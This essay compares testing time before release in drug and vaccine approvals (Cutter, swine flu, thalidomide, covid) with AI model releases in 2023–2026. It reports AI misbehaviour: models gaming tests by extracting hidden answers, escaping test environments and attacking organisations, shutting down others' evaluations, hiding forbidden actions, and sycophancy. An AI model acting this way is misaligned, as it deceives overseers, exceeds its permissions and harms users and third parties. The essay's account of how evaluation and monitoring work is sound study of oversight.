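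The final tests were supposed to catch any surviving virus, but a small sample can easily miss it. If one dose in 5,000 contains live virus, a test of 500 doses has about a 90% chance of finding none. A batch of 100,000 doses would then go out with about 20 infectious doses in it. The monkey test was also less sensitive than the tissue-culture test.

The government's reviewers could not see that the process was unreliable, because makers had to submit records only for the lots they wanted to release. A reviewer who saw four clean lots could not tell whether the company had made four lots or fourteen. Henry and Ottaviani identified the same problem with an applicant who can hide how long its research lasted.

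*The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of a book on the affair, lists faults in Cutter's own manufacturing: the company used an extremely virulent strain and switched to glass filters, a change that seemed trivial but had enormous consequences.

### Counting the toll and separating haste from bad tests

Counts of the victims differ. *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955* (Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall) attributed 204 cases to Cutter's vaccine, including 158 with paralysis and 11 deaths. Only 79 of the 204 people had received the vaccine. The others were relatives or members of the community who had caught the virus. *The Cutter Incident* (Nathanson and Langmuir, 1963) raised the total to more than 250 cases. *Press Release Statement by the President about the Polio Vaccine Situation*, on the US National Archives teaching site DocsTeach, gives about 164 people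 paralysed and 10 dead. Estimates of milder infections vary much more, from 70,000 people with mild polio in *Companies, Courts, and the Cutter Case* (Offit, 2005) to 200,000 infected on DocsTeach.

The licensing was hasty. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, attribute its speed to political pressure, and add that the Swedish researcher Sven Gard had presented evidence against Salk's method of killing the virus before the 1954 trial. But reviewers needed different information and better tests to find the fault. Another month reading the same records would probably not have exposed it, because those records left out the failed lots.

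The government's remedy also suggests that the quality of the tests mattered more than their length. The new rules required more consistent sampling and more tests at two critical points, including one on vaccine already in its final containers. Officials said production would not take much longer once the factories adopted these changes. The jury in the lawsuit likewise blamed the testing methods. It found by 10 votes to 2 that Cutter had not been negligent, but awarded damages because the company had implicitly guaranteed a safe vaccine.

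Haste may have mattered more in the decision to stop testing every lot in several laboratories. The Public Health Service argued that simply repeating the makers' tests added little safety. Its own figures from March 1954 suggest otherwise, since the government's tests had failed two lots and the makers' tests had failed two others.

A slower rollout could also have limited the harm. In the paralysis cases with known dates, paralysis began a median of nine days after injection with Cutter's vaccine. Doctors reported the first case on 25 April and Cutter recalled its vaccine two days later, but about 400,000 people had already received it. If officials had used each maker's vaccine in one small area and waited three weeks, they would probably have seen the outbreak before most of those injections.

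A long delay would also have caused harm. Langmuir and colleagues reported preliminary figures for May to October 1955 on children aged 6 to 10 in upstate New York. The rate of paralytic polio was 4.0 per 100,000 among vaccinated children and 20.9 per 100,000 among the unvaccinated. If the vaccine caused the whole difference, leaving a million children unvaccinated that season would have led to about 170 extra cases of paralysis, roughly as many as Cutter's vaccine caused. This is only a rough estimate, because the two groups may have differed in other ways, but it supports a pause of a few weeks in spring over one that lasted through the summer.

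### Swine flu, 1976: deciding too much at once

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus related to the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Nobody knew whether it would spread. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

*Field Trials*, a chapter of Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's official review, describes how officials worked out the timetable the next day. Manufacturers would make about 200 million doses, and vaccination would start in July if deliveries allowed and finish before winter. Nobody fixed the end date, and while two senior health officials told Congress that vaccination would end in November, the official closest to production expected late December.

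Russell Alexander, a member of the government's vaccine advisory committee, favoured making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread. Sabin at first supported mass vaccination and later called for a stockpile too, but neither of them could stop the programme.

Vaccination began in October, and more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by the time officials suspended the programme in December. Doctors had reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and later studies put the excess risk at roughly one case per 100,000 people vaccinated. The pandemic never came. The trials that spring had involved only several thousand volunteers and were unlikely to detect a harm that rare, however long the volunteers were followed. A trial would need about 300,000 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one case.

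In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Neustadt and Fineberg criticised specialists for being overconfident in theories based on little evidence. They also thought officials had decided more in March than they needed to. The approach of winter was a good reason to start making vaccine, but the decision to inject it could have waited for evidence that the virus was spreading. Officials had not agreed in advance what evidence would make them reconsider.

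### Kelsey and thalidomide: refusing an incomplete application

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, had just joined the FDA when the William S. Merrell Company applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide as a sedative. People in West Germany and Britain were already taking it. Under the law at the time, Merrell could start selling the drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected.

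Kelsey and her colleagues found the evidence inadequate. Many of the clinical reports read more like testimonials than studies, and Merrell had supplied too little information about the drug's long-term toxicity and how the body absorbed and excreted it. In November Kelsey told the company that its application was incomplete, which stopped the 60-day review period until it applied again. She did the same with later submissions.

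Merrell had hoped for a quick approval. Its representatives contacted Kelsey about 50 times, by the usual count, through phone calls, letters and visits. They also complained to her superiors that she was being unreasonable, but her superiors backed her.

In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* describing numbness and tingling in the hands and feet of patients who had taken thalidomide for months. Short studies could easily have missed this delayed harm. She asked Merrell to investigate. She also worried that a drug that damaged adult nerves might harm a foetus, and in May she asked for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy.

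By the end of November 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and its German manufacturer had withdrawn it. Merrell withdrew its application to sell the drug in the United States in March 1962. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but investigators identified only 17 in the United States. Merrell's trial tablets caused some of those 17 cases. The company had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors, and it didn't need the FDA's approval to do so. Kelsey could block the sale of the drug, but she couldn't block this supposed research.

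Kelsey first refused the application because Merrell had not shown the drug to be safe, and the law let her refuse for lack of evidence. She did not predict the birth defects at that point. Waiting also did patients little harm, because those who needed a sedative could take another one. In October 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval after 60 days and required companies to show that their drugs worked. Reviewers still face deadlines, and a later section gives statistics on them.

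### Two months of follow-up for covid vaccines

By September 2020 several covid vaccines were in their final trials, and President Donald Trump had suggested that one might be ready before the election on 3 November. Companies planned to seek emergency use authorisation, which lets a product be used before it is fully licensed. The FDA drafted guidance asking for a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, meaning that at least half of a trial's participants had to be followed for that long.

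Philip Krause and Marion Gruber, senior vaccine officials at the FDA, explained the choice in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that October. Harmful immune reactions to earlier vaccines had generally begun within six weeks of vaccination, so two months of follow-up would cover that period. It would also help show whether protection lasted beyond the body's first, short-lived immune response.

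Trump said on 23 September that the guidance sounded political and the White House might not approve it. His officials held it up for about two weeks. On 6 October the FDA published the two-month criterion anyway, in briefing papers for a public meeting of its outside advisers, and the White House cleared the guidance the same day. Trump called the rules a "political hit job" that would make approval before the election harder.

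Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November, applied for authorisation on 20 November after reaching the two-month median follow-up, and received it on 11 December. Moderna's vaccine followed a week later. In Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people, 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group developed covid in the main analysis, an efficacy of 95%. On the day of the first authorisation, newspapers reported that the White House chief of staff had told the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to authorise the vaccine that day or resign. Hahn disputed the account.

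The rule caused a delay of about a week and a half, counting from Pfizer's first results. The full delay may have been longer, because Pfizer had dropped an earlier look at its data after talking to the FDA. Covid was killing more than 1,000 Americans a day by then, but an earlier authorisation would have saved only some of them, since the first doses were few and took time to work. Waiting may have made people more willing to accept the vaccine. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who would probably or definitely take one had fallen from 72% in May to 51% in September.

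Trials that met the two-month rule could still miss some harms. In 2021 US health officials found about 40 cases of heart inflammation per million second doses in males aged 12 to 29. Symptoms usually began within days, well inside the follow-up period, but the trials included too few males of that age to detect a risk of 1 in 25,000.

### Saving time by overlapping phases

Covid vaccines reached the public in under a year mainly because developers carried out steps at the same time that they had usually done in sequence. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, published in June 2020, cites reports that vaccines had taken more than ten years on average, and treats development as tracks that can overlap. Pfizer combined its early and late trials under one plan, and regulators began reading data before the applications were complete. The US government also paid for large-scale manufacturing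 before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If a vaccine had failed, the government would have lost money and thrown the doses away, but nobody outside the trials would have received them.

The planners of 1955 had used the same method. The National Foundation ordered polio vaccine in August 1954, eight months before it knew the results of the field trial, and manufacturers began sending records to the government laboratory in January. This saved time without removing a safety test. Releasing lots that the government had not tested itself also saved time, but children bore the risk.

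A company can recruit more people to reach a given number of infections sooner, but it cannot shorten the two months of follow-up each person needs after the last injection. Pfizer's main trial began on 27 July, with three weeks between doses, so even its first volunteers could not complete two months of follow-up until 17 October. For half of the participants to do so before the election, Pfizer would have had to inject them much faster.

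### Who could refuse, and on what grounds

The four decisions differed in who could refuse and in how people justified the amount of testing.

| Decision | Who could say no | Grounds for the length of testing | Was the reasoning public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine, 1955 | The health secretary, advised by the government laboratory | No stated grounds for the length of the final review | Partly: the field trial's results were public, but makers did not have to report failed lots even to the government |
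| Swine flu vaccine, 1976 | The president and senior health officials | The approach of winter | The timetable was, but officials had set no conditions for stopping |
| Thalidomide, 1960–61 | The FDA's reviewer, backed by her superiors | Named gaps in the company's evidence | No, the dispute became widely known only in 1962 |
| Covid vaccines, 2020 | The FDA, though the White House could delay its guidance | Past vaccine reactions had mostly begun within six weeks | Yes |

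Kelsey and the FDA's vaccine officials could withhold permission the companies needed, whereas Eddy and Alexander could only advise, and Eddy's warning apparently did not reach the people making the decision. Formal power seems to have mattered more than publicity, since Kelsey prevailed while the public knew nothing about the dispute. Publicity helped in 2020 because the resistance came from above the FDA, and the White House could no longer quietly block the agency's criterion once the agency had published it.

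Of these requirements, only the two-month rule set a number of weeks based on how long a harm takes to appear. Companies knew when they would meet it, and critics could dispute the six-week figure directly. Kelsey's request was open-ended, so an honest company might have struggled to tell when it had provided enough.

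## The record of AI releases, 2023 to 2026

The companies that released the leading AI models between 2023 and 2026 generally needed nobody's permission to do so, whereas the maker of thalidomide needed a regulator's permission to sell the drug. The AI companies decided for themselves how long to test a model and whether an external evaluator, meaning a tester who does not work for the developer, would see it before release. One such evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do without human help. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side."

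### How long testers had

An evaluation window is the time testers have with an AI model before the developer releases it or starts using it internally. Its length sometimes appears in the evaluators' reports or in the developer's system card, a published report on the model's capabilities, tests and risks. For some models, the only figures come from people who spoke to newspapers anonymously.

The testing times for three OpenAI models come from newspapers. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* relays a Washington Post story about GPT-4o, and its *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays an April 2025 Financial Times story comparing o3 with GPT-4. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected several other figures from system cards and evaluators' reports.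 *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) takes its figures from Anthropic's system cards. In its card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also describes how long it held that model back from its own staff. METR (2026) did not say how long it worked on GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Released | Model | Tester | Evaluation window | Who gives the figure | Source |
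|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Staff and outside testers | About six months | Financial Times | The Decoder |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI's safety staff | About a week | Unnamed staff | The Decoder |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | About a week | Tester | miclchen |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | A week, with an earlier version | Tester | METR |
| April 2025 | o3 | Staff and outside testers | Days | Unnamed staff and testers | The Decoder |
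| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | External evaluators | A week | Company | Charnock and colleagues |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | Four weeks of access, three of testing | Tester | METR, miclchen |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Microsoft's testing team | Several weeks | Company | miclchen |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute | Under a week | Company | Charnock and colleagues |
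| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks | Tester | miclchen |
| February 2026 (internal use only) | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Anthropic staff | 24 hours | Company | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, on biological risks | Eight days | Company | miclchen |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Not stated | Not applicable | METR |

The 2025 headlines about testing time falling from six months for GPT-4 to a few days for o3 compared figures that measure different things. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 says the months before release were spent improving the model as well as testing it. The few days for o3 are the time individual testers said they had. METR's figures allow a fairer comparison because the same organisation did the testing each time. Its testing periods rose from about a week in February 2025 to three weeks in August, then fell to two in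 November. In the summer of 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks.

Since 2025, only METR's access to GPT-5 has clearly reached the 20 working days that a European code of practice considers appropriate for most models. Even then, METR delivered its preliminary results on 1 August and OpenAI released the model on 7 August, so OpenAI would have had six days to understand and respond to any alarming finding before the planned release.

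All of these figures come from people with an interest in them. Staff who talk to reporters may be unhappier than their colleagues, and a company can leave an embarrassingly short testing period out of its system card. Sometimes a company releases a model without a card. Nolan and Kahn (2025) found in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had done this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, despite earlier promises to governments. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming. It did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had also tested the model.

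### What a few weeks leave out

Evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing benchmarks and try simple ways around a model's safeguards, which is enough to find obvious problems. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. They also cannot build a good scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task.

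These omissions tend to make a model look less capable than it is, because a model that fails with a crude scaffold might succeed with a better one. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR used only simple scaffolds to test o3 and expected more effort to produce higher scores. OpenAI's system card for o1, an earlier model, reports that METR could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities in the time it had, partly because many of the failures looked fixable.

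A longer window also gives evaluators time to check whether an alarming result was a mistake. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the developer has to assign staff to support the evaluators and may have to postpone the release. The model may also change so much during a month of testing that the results no longer apply to the released version. Developers can reduce the delay by giving testers a checkpoint, an intermediate version saved before training ends. A former OpenAI employee called this bad practice, while the company said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

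The number of days is a poor measure of how much testing took place. Evaluators told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Two weeks on such a connection may allow less testing than three days of unrestricted use.

More time might not have solved METR's main problem in testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which was how to score attempts in which the model cheated. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Sol sometimes exploited flaws in the tests, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the attempts in which Sol cheated gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13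 to 11,400 hours.

METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, citing the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, therefore supplied part of the evidence for METR's conclusion. It also had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to mistake the arrangement for formal oversight.

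### Google's Bard: a recommendation removed

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, under pressure from the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT. The New York Times reported the following month that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch because they thought Bard produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the newspaper, Jen Gennai, who led the review group, removed their recommendation from the risk assessment and played down the dangers.

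Gennai replied that Bard was an experiment, so it was not the reviewers' job to say whether it should launch. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks the reviewers had missed. On either account, the executives who approved Bard received a risk assessment without the reviewers' advice against launching. If Gennai was right about the procedure, Google had removed its reviewers from the release decision just by calling Bard an experiment, even though the public could use it.

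### GPT-4o and o3: testing to a launch date

In 2024 OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o and sent out invitations to the launch party before staff had begun testing the model for catastrophic risks. Three people told the Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new set of tests to meet that date. The tests took a week, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

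OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. An unnamed member of the testing team said that staff had completed all the tests on a compressed timetable, which was "just not the best way to do it". The dispute is therefore about whether a bad result could still have stopped the launch. The party invitations suggest that leaders expected to launch on time, but companies also plan parties for launches they might have to postpone. OpenAI did delay GPT-4o's voice feature for further safety tests.

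Leaders may also have thought that their staff exaggerated the danger. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in 2019 that an earlier model, GPT-2, was too dangerous to release publicly. Two students matched its performance a few months later, and by 2024 its abilities looked very weak. No public evidence links a particular harm to a problem that longer catastrophic-risk testing of GPT-4o would have found.

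Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) describes an April 2025 Financial Times report in which eight people, some OpenAI staff and some outside testers, said they now had "just days" for evaluations that had once taken months. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," one tester said, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. This is the most direct evidence in the report that a few days of testing can miss something important, though it is one unnamed person's recollection. A larger team might also have found them sooner.

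OpenAI had promised to test whether someone could make its models more dangerous through specialised extra training, for example in biology. The Financial Times also found that the company had run these tests only on older, less capable models. OpenAI therefore had little evidence about what its newer models could do after such training, and extra days of testing alone would not solve that problem.

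OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is plausible for tests that a computer can run and score, but less convincing for work that depends on human ingenuity, such as devising a new way to misuse a model.

### An update that "felt" wrong

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o too agreeable. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI was unusually candid about how this happened.

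OpenAI's standard tests of the update had generally produced good results, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model at length before a launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not identified flattery as the problem, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user feedback and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, considered that decision the company's biggest mistake in the affair.

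OpenAI's account does not mention a deadline, and a longer trial of the same kind could have made the decision worse. Users rated the model on whether they liked its answers, and people tend to like flattery, so another month of ratings would probably have strengthened the case for release. The expert testers had noticed something the ratings missed. Like the Challenger engineers, who could not quantify their concern about the cold, they had no figures to set against the data supporting release.

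OpenAI had clear evidence of the problem within two days of completing the release. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users by then, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days' exposure could have affected many of them. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many suffered harm.

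The company then promised to block a launch if testers judged that a model's behaviour was a problem, even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before a general release. Volunteers who know they are testing a model might notice flattery that ordinary users reward, if someone asks them about more than whether they liked the answers.

### Warnings about monitoring during tests

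In September 2026, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported for the New York Times, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months earlier that nobody was adequately monitoring the newest models during testing. According to the full article, which DT Next reprinted, executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

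OpenAI did not accept that it had neglected security. A spokesperson said that the company took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, though he recognised "a need to move faster". The newspaper disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Its reporters saw some of the employees' messages, so the evidence of a warning is stronger than in the GPT-4o dispute, where it rests on interviews.

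In the summer of 2026, months after the warnings, OpenAI models broke out of their test environments and attacked several organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody has publicly established that the monitoring the employees wanted would have prevented this. But OpenAI conceded in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every test and training run in which models used tools.

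Unlike most of the complainants in earlier sections, the two employees feared the trial itself, because the product could do harm while the testers were still deciding whether it was safe. A hurried trial of a drug or an aircraft can also injure people, but the main worry is usually that a dangerous product will pass. A longer trial of the AI product with the same monitoring would have created more opportunities for harm.

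### Models that companies held back

Companies have also delayed models or limited who could use them. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview after finding that it could discover and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic instead gave the model to a few partners for defensive work, and noted that its safety policy had not required this restriction. OpenAI also began with a small group of partners when it launched GPT-5.6 that June. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the US government had asked it to do so.

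OpenAI went further in August and interrupted its research. On 7 August it determined that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the most serious level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* describes the slowdown that followed as possibly the first time a leading developer had publicly delayed a model because of such abilities. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many tests of Astra had also stopped, and staff were moving them to more secure systems, starting with safety work.

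In late September OpenAI disclosed that its new safeguards had failed to keep a model off the internet, and it paused the training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The New York Times reported that the company's researchers had raised the security concerns behind that decision. This is the clearest public case of AI staff's safety concerns prevailing over a planned release.

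Outside researchers welcomed the decision but could not check it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University argued that such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process alone. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate odd, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes failed. He also noted that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Without that, outsiders cannot judge whether the delay was the right length.

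Anthropic at first saw no need to follow OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic said on 14 August that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed. But in a 31 August post, it disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

These pauses are weak evidence of what companies do without public scrutiny. OpenAI paused after a breach had become public, when carrying on as before would have been unusually damaging. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Staff who can easily find other jobs have power that the engineers at Thiokol lacked, but only if leaders believe they will leave.

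Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that slowing down was meant to give developers enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not to impose a fixed delay. A two-week pause was enough only if the new safeguards worked by the end of it, and OpenAI had to pause again in September when some failed.

By November the dispute had spread from particular models to whether companies should release their most powerful ones at all. For *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely sell their unreleased models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Several feared executives would put profit first.

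OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back a model even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. The article drew on more than two dozen sources, but not all of them worked for the two companies, which employ thousands of people, so it doesn't show what share of employees agree. The disagreement was also still in progress, since the companies had not released the models in question.

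### Why some evaluators say tests before release come too late

The most powerful models could still do harm if companies kept them internal, as one proposal in that debate suggested, because staff give models access to internal systems and let them work with little supervision. Mills quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model with bad aims would already cause damage during training or internal tests.

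METR was already moving towards this view in 2025, when it tested GPT-5 and wrote that developers should ideally carry out such evaluations before or during training. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, summarises METR's argument that internal use can expose sensitive systems to a powerful model long before any release. Employees may have been using the model for months when an external evaluator arrives in the last few weeks before release.

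In February 2026, Anthropic tried testing a model, Claude Mythos Preview, before wide internal use. It had previously let staff use new versions as soon as tests run during training looked acceptable. This time it limited access to a small group for 24 hours while teams ran about a dozen sets of tests, including replaying a week of real requests from Anthropic's programmers and trying to persuade the model to steal its own weights, the numerical settings that make it work. The reviewers found no evidence of coherent bad aims and recommended going ahead. Wider internal use began on 24 February.

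The 24-hour review missed the worst behaviour. In a later test, a researcher asked an early version to break out of a secure computer and send him a message. It succeeded, but it also posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. When an employee asked the model to stop one evaluation, it shut down similar ones belonging to other staff. In a few cases it took actions it appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions.

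Anthropic gives several reasons for the failure. The 24-hour limit encouraged testers to concentrate on blatant faults. The automated tests could not easily reproduce the long working sessions in which the trouble later appeared, and a small group of users could not try as many kinds of task as the whole company. Some of the behaviour was also extremely rare. Attempts at concealment occurred in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions. By the rule of three, testers would have needed more than 300,000 realistic interactions for a 95% chance of seeing one.

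This is the best-documented case of a short AI evaluation period missing dangerous behaviour, and the documentation comes from Anthropic itself. The consequences were limited, and Anthropic judged the risk manageable. It plans to repeat the hold with future models, adding practice runs beforehand and more tests in realistic working conditions, but has not said that the hold will be longer. A second day of testing would have added little if the tests cannot reproduce long sessions, but expanding access gradually from ten employees to a hundred might have exposed the problem while fewer systems were at risk.

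Companies still need to test a model before its public release, even if they tested it earlier. Criminals can misuse a model only once they have access to it, and GPT-4o's flattery mattered because so many people relied on its advice. Companies also often change a model between its first internal use and its release. Hobbhahn's argument supports keeping the existing sign-off before public launch and adding one before internal use, and perhaps another before training continues.

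External evaluators would need much more access to take part in those decisions. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it, because this suggested that the company would also catch worse misbehavior. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would have to work out whether it had improved or had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks it couldn't do this with a conventional pre-release test, because the evidence would be in the developer's internal systems.

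## Experiments on people and AI models deciding under pressure

Unlike an inquiry, an experiment can test what people would have decided without the pressure. But none of the experiments below combines a short trial, staff who object and an executive with a launch date. Each isolates one part of the dispute, such as the decision maker's role, an earlier near miss, a shortage of time or the cost of more evidence.

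### A company board and a dangerous drug

In *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, J. Scott Armstrong (1977) asked groups to act as the seven-member board of Upjohn, an American drug company. He adapted the case from a real decision in 1969 about an antibiotic called Panalba. Participants read that the drug caused an estimated 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths a year and that rivals sold safer substitutes at about the same price. A panel of impartial scientists had unanimously recommended a ban, and the FDA planned to impose one. Each board had 45 minutes to choose one of five responses, which ranged from recalling Panalba at once to continuing to market it while using legal and political means to block the ban.

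None of the 57 groups in the basic version recalled the drug, and 79% chose to fight the ban, as the real Upjohn had done. Armstrong also described the company's decision to 71 students, academics and managers who were not playing a role. Of these, 97% called it irresponsible, and 2% said they would have made it as chairman.

Across all versions of the case, the study involved almost 2,000 people from 10 countries. Most were management students, and the rest were managers on training courses. In the basic version, 81% of the younger groups fought the ban, compared with 73% of the 15 older groups, which came mostly from the training courses. The difference could easily be due to chance.

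Armstrong thought that the role of director caused the result, so he varied the role. In one version, company policy required directors to maximise profits. About the same share of groups fought the ban as before (76%), which suggests that participants had already assumed this was their job. Yet when Armstrong asked 268 participants before the exercise how they would act as managers, 76% said they would consider everyone the firm affected.

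Two other versions changed the decisions. In one, company policy was for directors to consider customers, employees and other affected groups. In the other, some of those groups had representatives on the board. Participants in both versions received estimates of what each option would cost the people affected. The share of participant groups that fought the ban fell to 23% and 22% respectively, but most still chose a compromise, and only 12% and 29% recalled the drug.

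In the estimates, a recall would cost stockholders $20 million and customers nothing. Blocking the ban would cost stockholders $4 million, but customers would lose $33.8 million through deaths and illness. Armstrong gave these figures to some groups without changing their role, and those groups were no less likely to fight the ban. A board can apparently see an estimate of the harm to customers and still not treat that harm as its concern.

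The role descriptions partly encouraged this outcome. Three of the seven directors started out in favour of Panalba, and the president had notes on a judge who might delay the FDA and a politician who might overrule it. No director in the basic version represented patients. But far fewer groups fought the ban in the version with the broader company policy, which used the same seven roles, so the role descriptions cannot explain the whole result.

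The Panalba experiment is good evidence that a role can change how people respond to a known danger. It is weaker evidence about sign-offs after short trials, because the boards had clear evidence of harm and were deciding about a drug already on sale. It also cannot show the effect of a deadline, because every group had the same 45 minutes. Participants knew that nobody would die, but Armstrong argues that role-play is usually a fair guide to behaviour. He found substantial differences between role-play and other methods in only 2 of 13 comparisons.

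### How a lucky escape affects the next decision

A near miss is an event in which luck helped prevent a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a manager whose space mission had succeeded, narrowly escaped failure or failed. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a narrow escape as after a success, and lower after a failure. A leader who overrides a warning and is lucky may therefore face no consequences, and the organisation may see no reason to investigate.

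Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses affect later choices. Participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive it in dangerous weather. Everyone received the same data on failures, but only some also received a paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read it were more likely to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley's explanation is that people count near misses as successes and so feel safer, even if the calculated risk has not changed.

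A few escapes are weak evidence of safety. If people already have a reliable estimate of the risk, perhaps from a long series of tests, the escapes should hardly change it.

Near misses can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, applied the idea to other hazards, including a hurricane and a storm threatening an oil rig. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes their finding that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. People who see it as a disaster that almost happened tend to take more precautions.

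The experiments suggest that managers would be more cautious if a fault report described how close the device came to failing. After the shuttle flight of April 1985, for example, engineers could truthfully have said either that the joint had held or that the first ring had failed and the second had begun to burn.

The results support Starbuck and Milliken's claim that success makes organisations less careful. They test Vaughan's normalization of deviance less directly. That developed at NASA over years of formal reviews, whereas a participant who reads a paragraph and makes a choice has no colleagues to persuade and no earlier decisions to defend. The experiments show that a near miss can make an individual more willing to proceed, but not how much this contributed to any real accident.

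### Whether staff report a fault when time is short

Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, found that the urgency of a close deadline can make staff more willing to report a fault, although one might expect the opposite. The "mum effect" is people's reluctance to pass on bad news.

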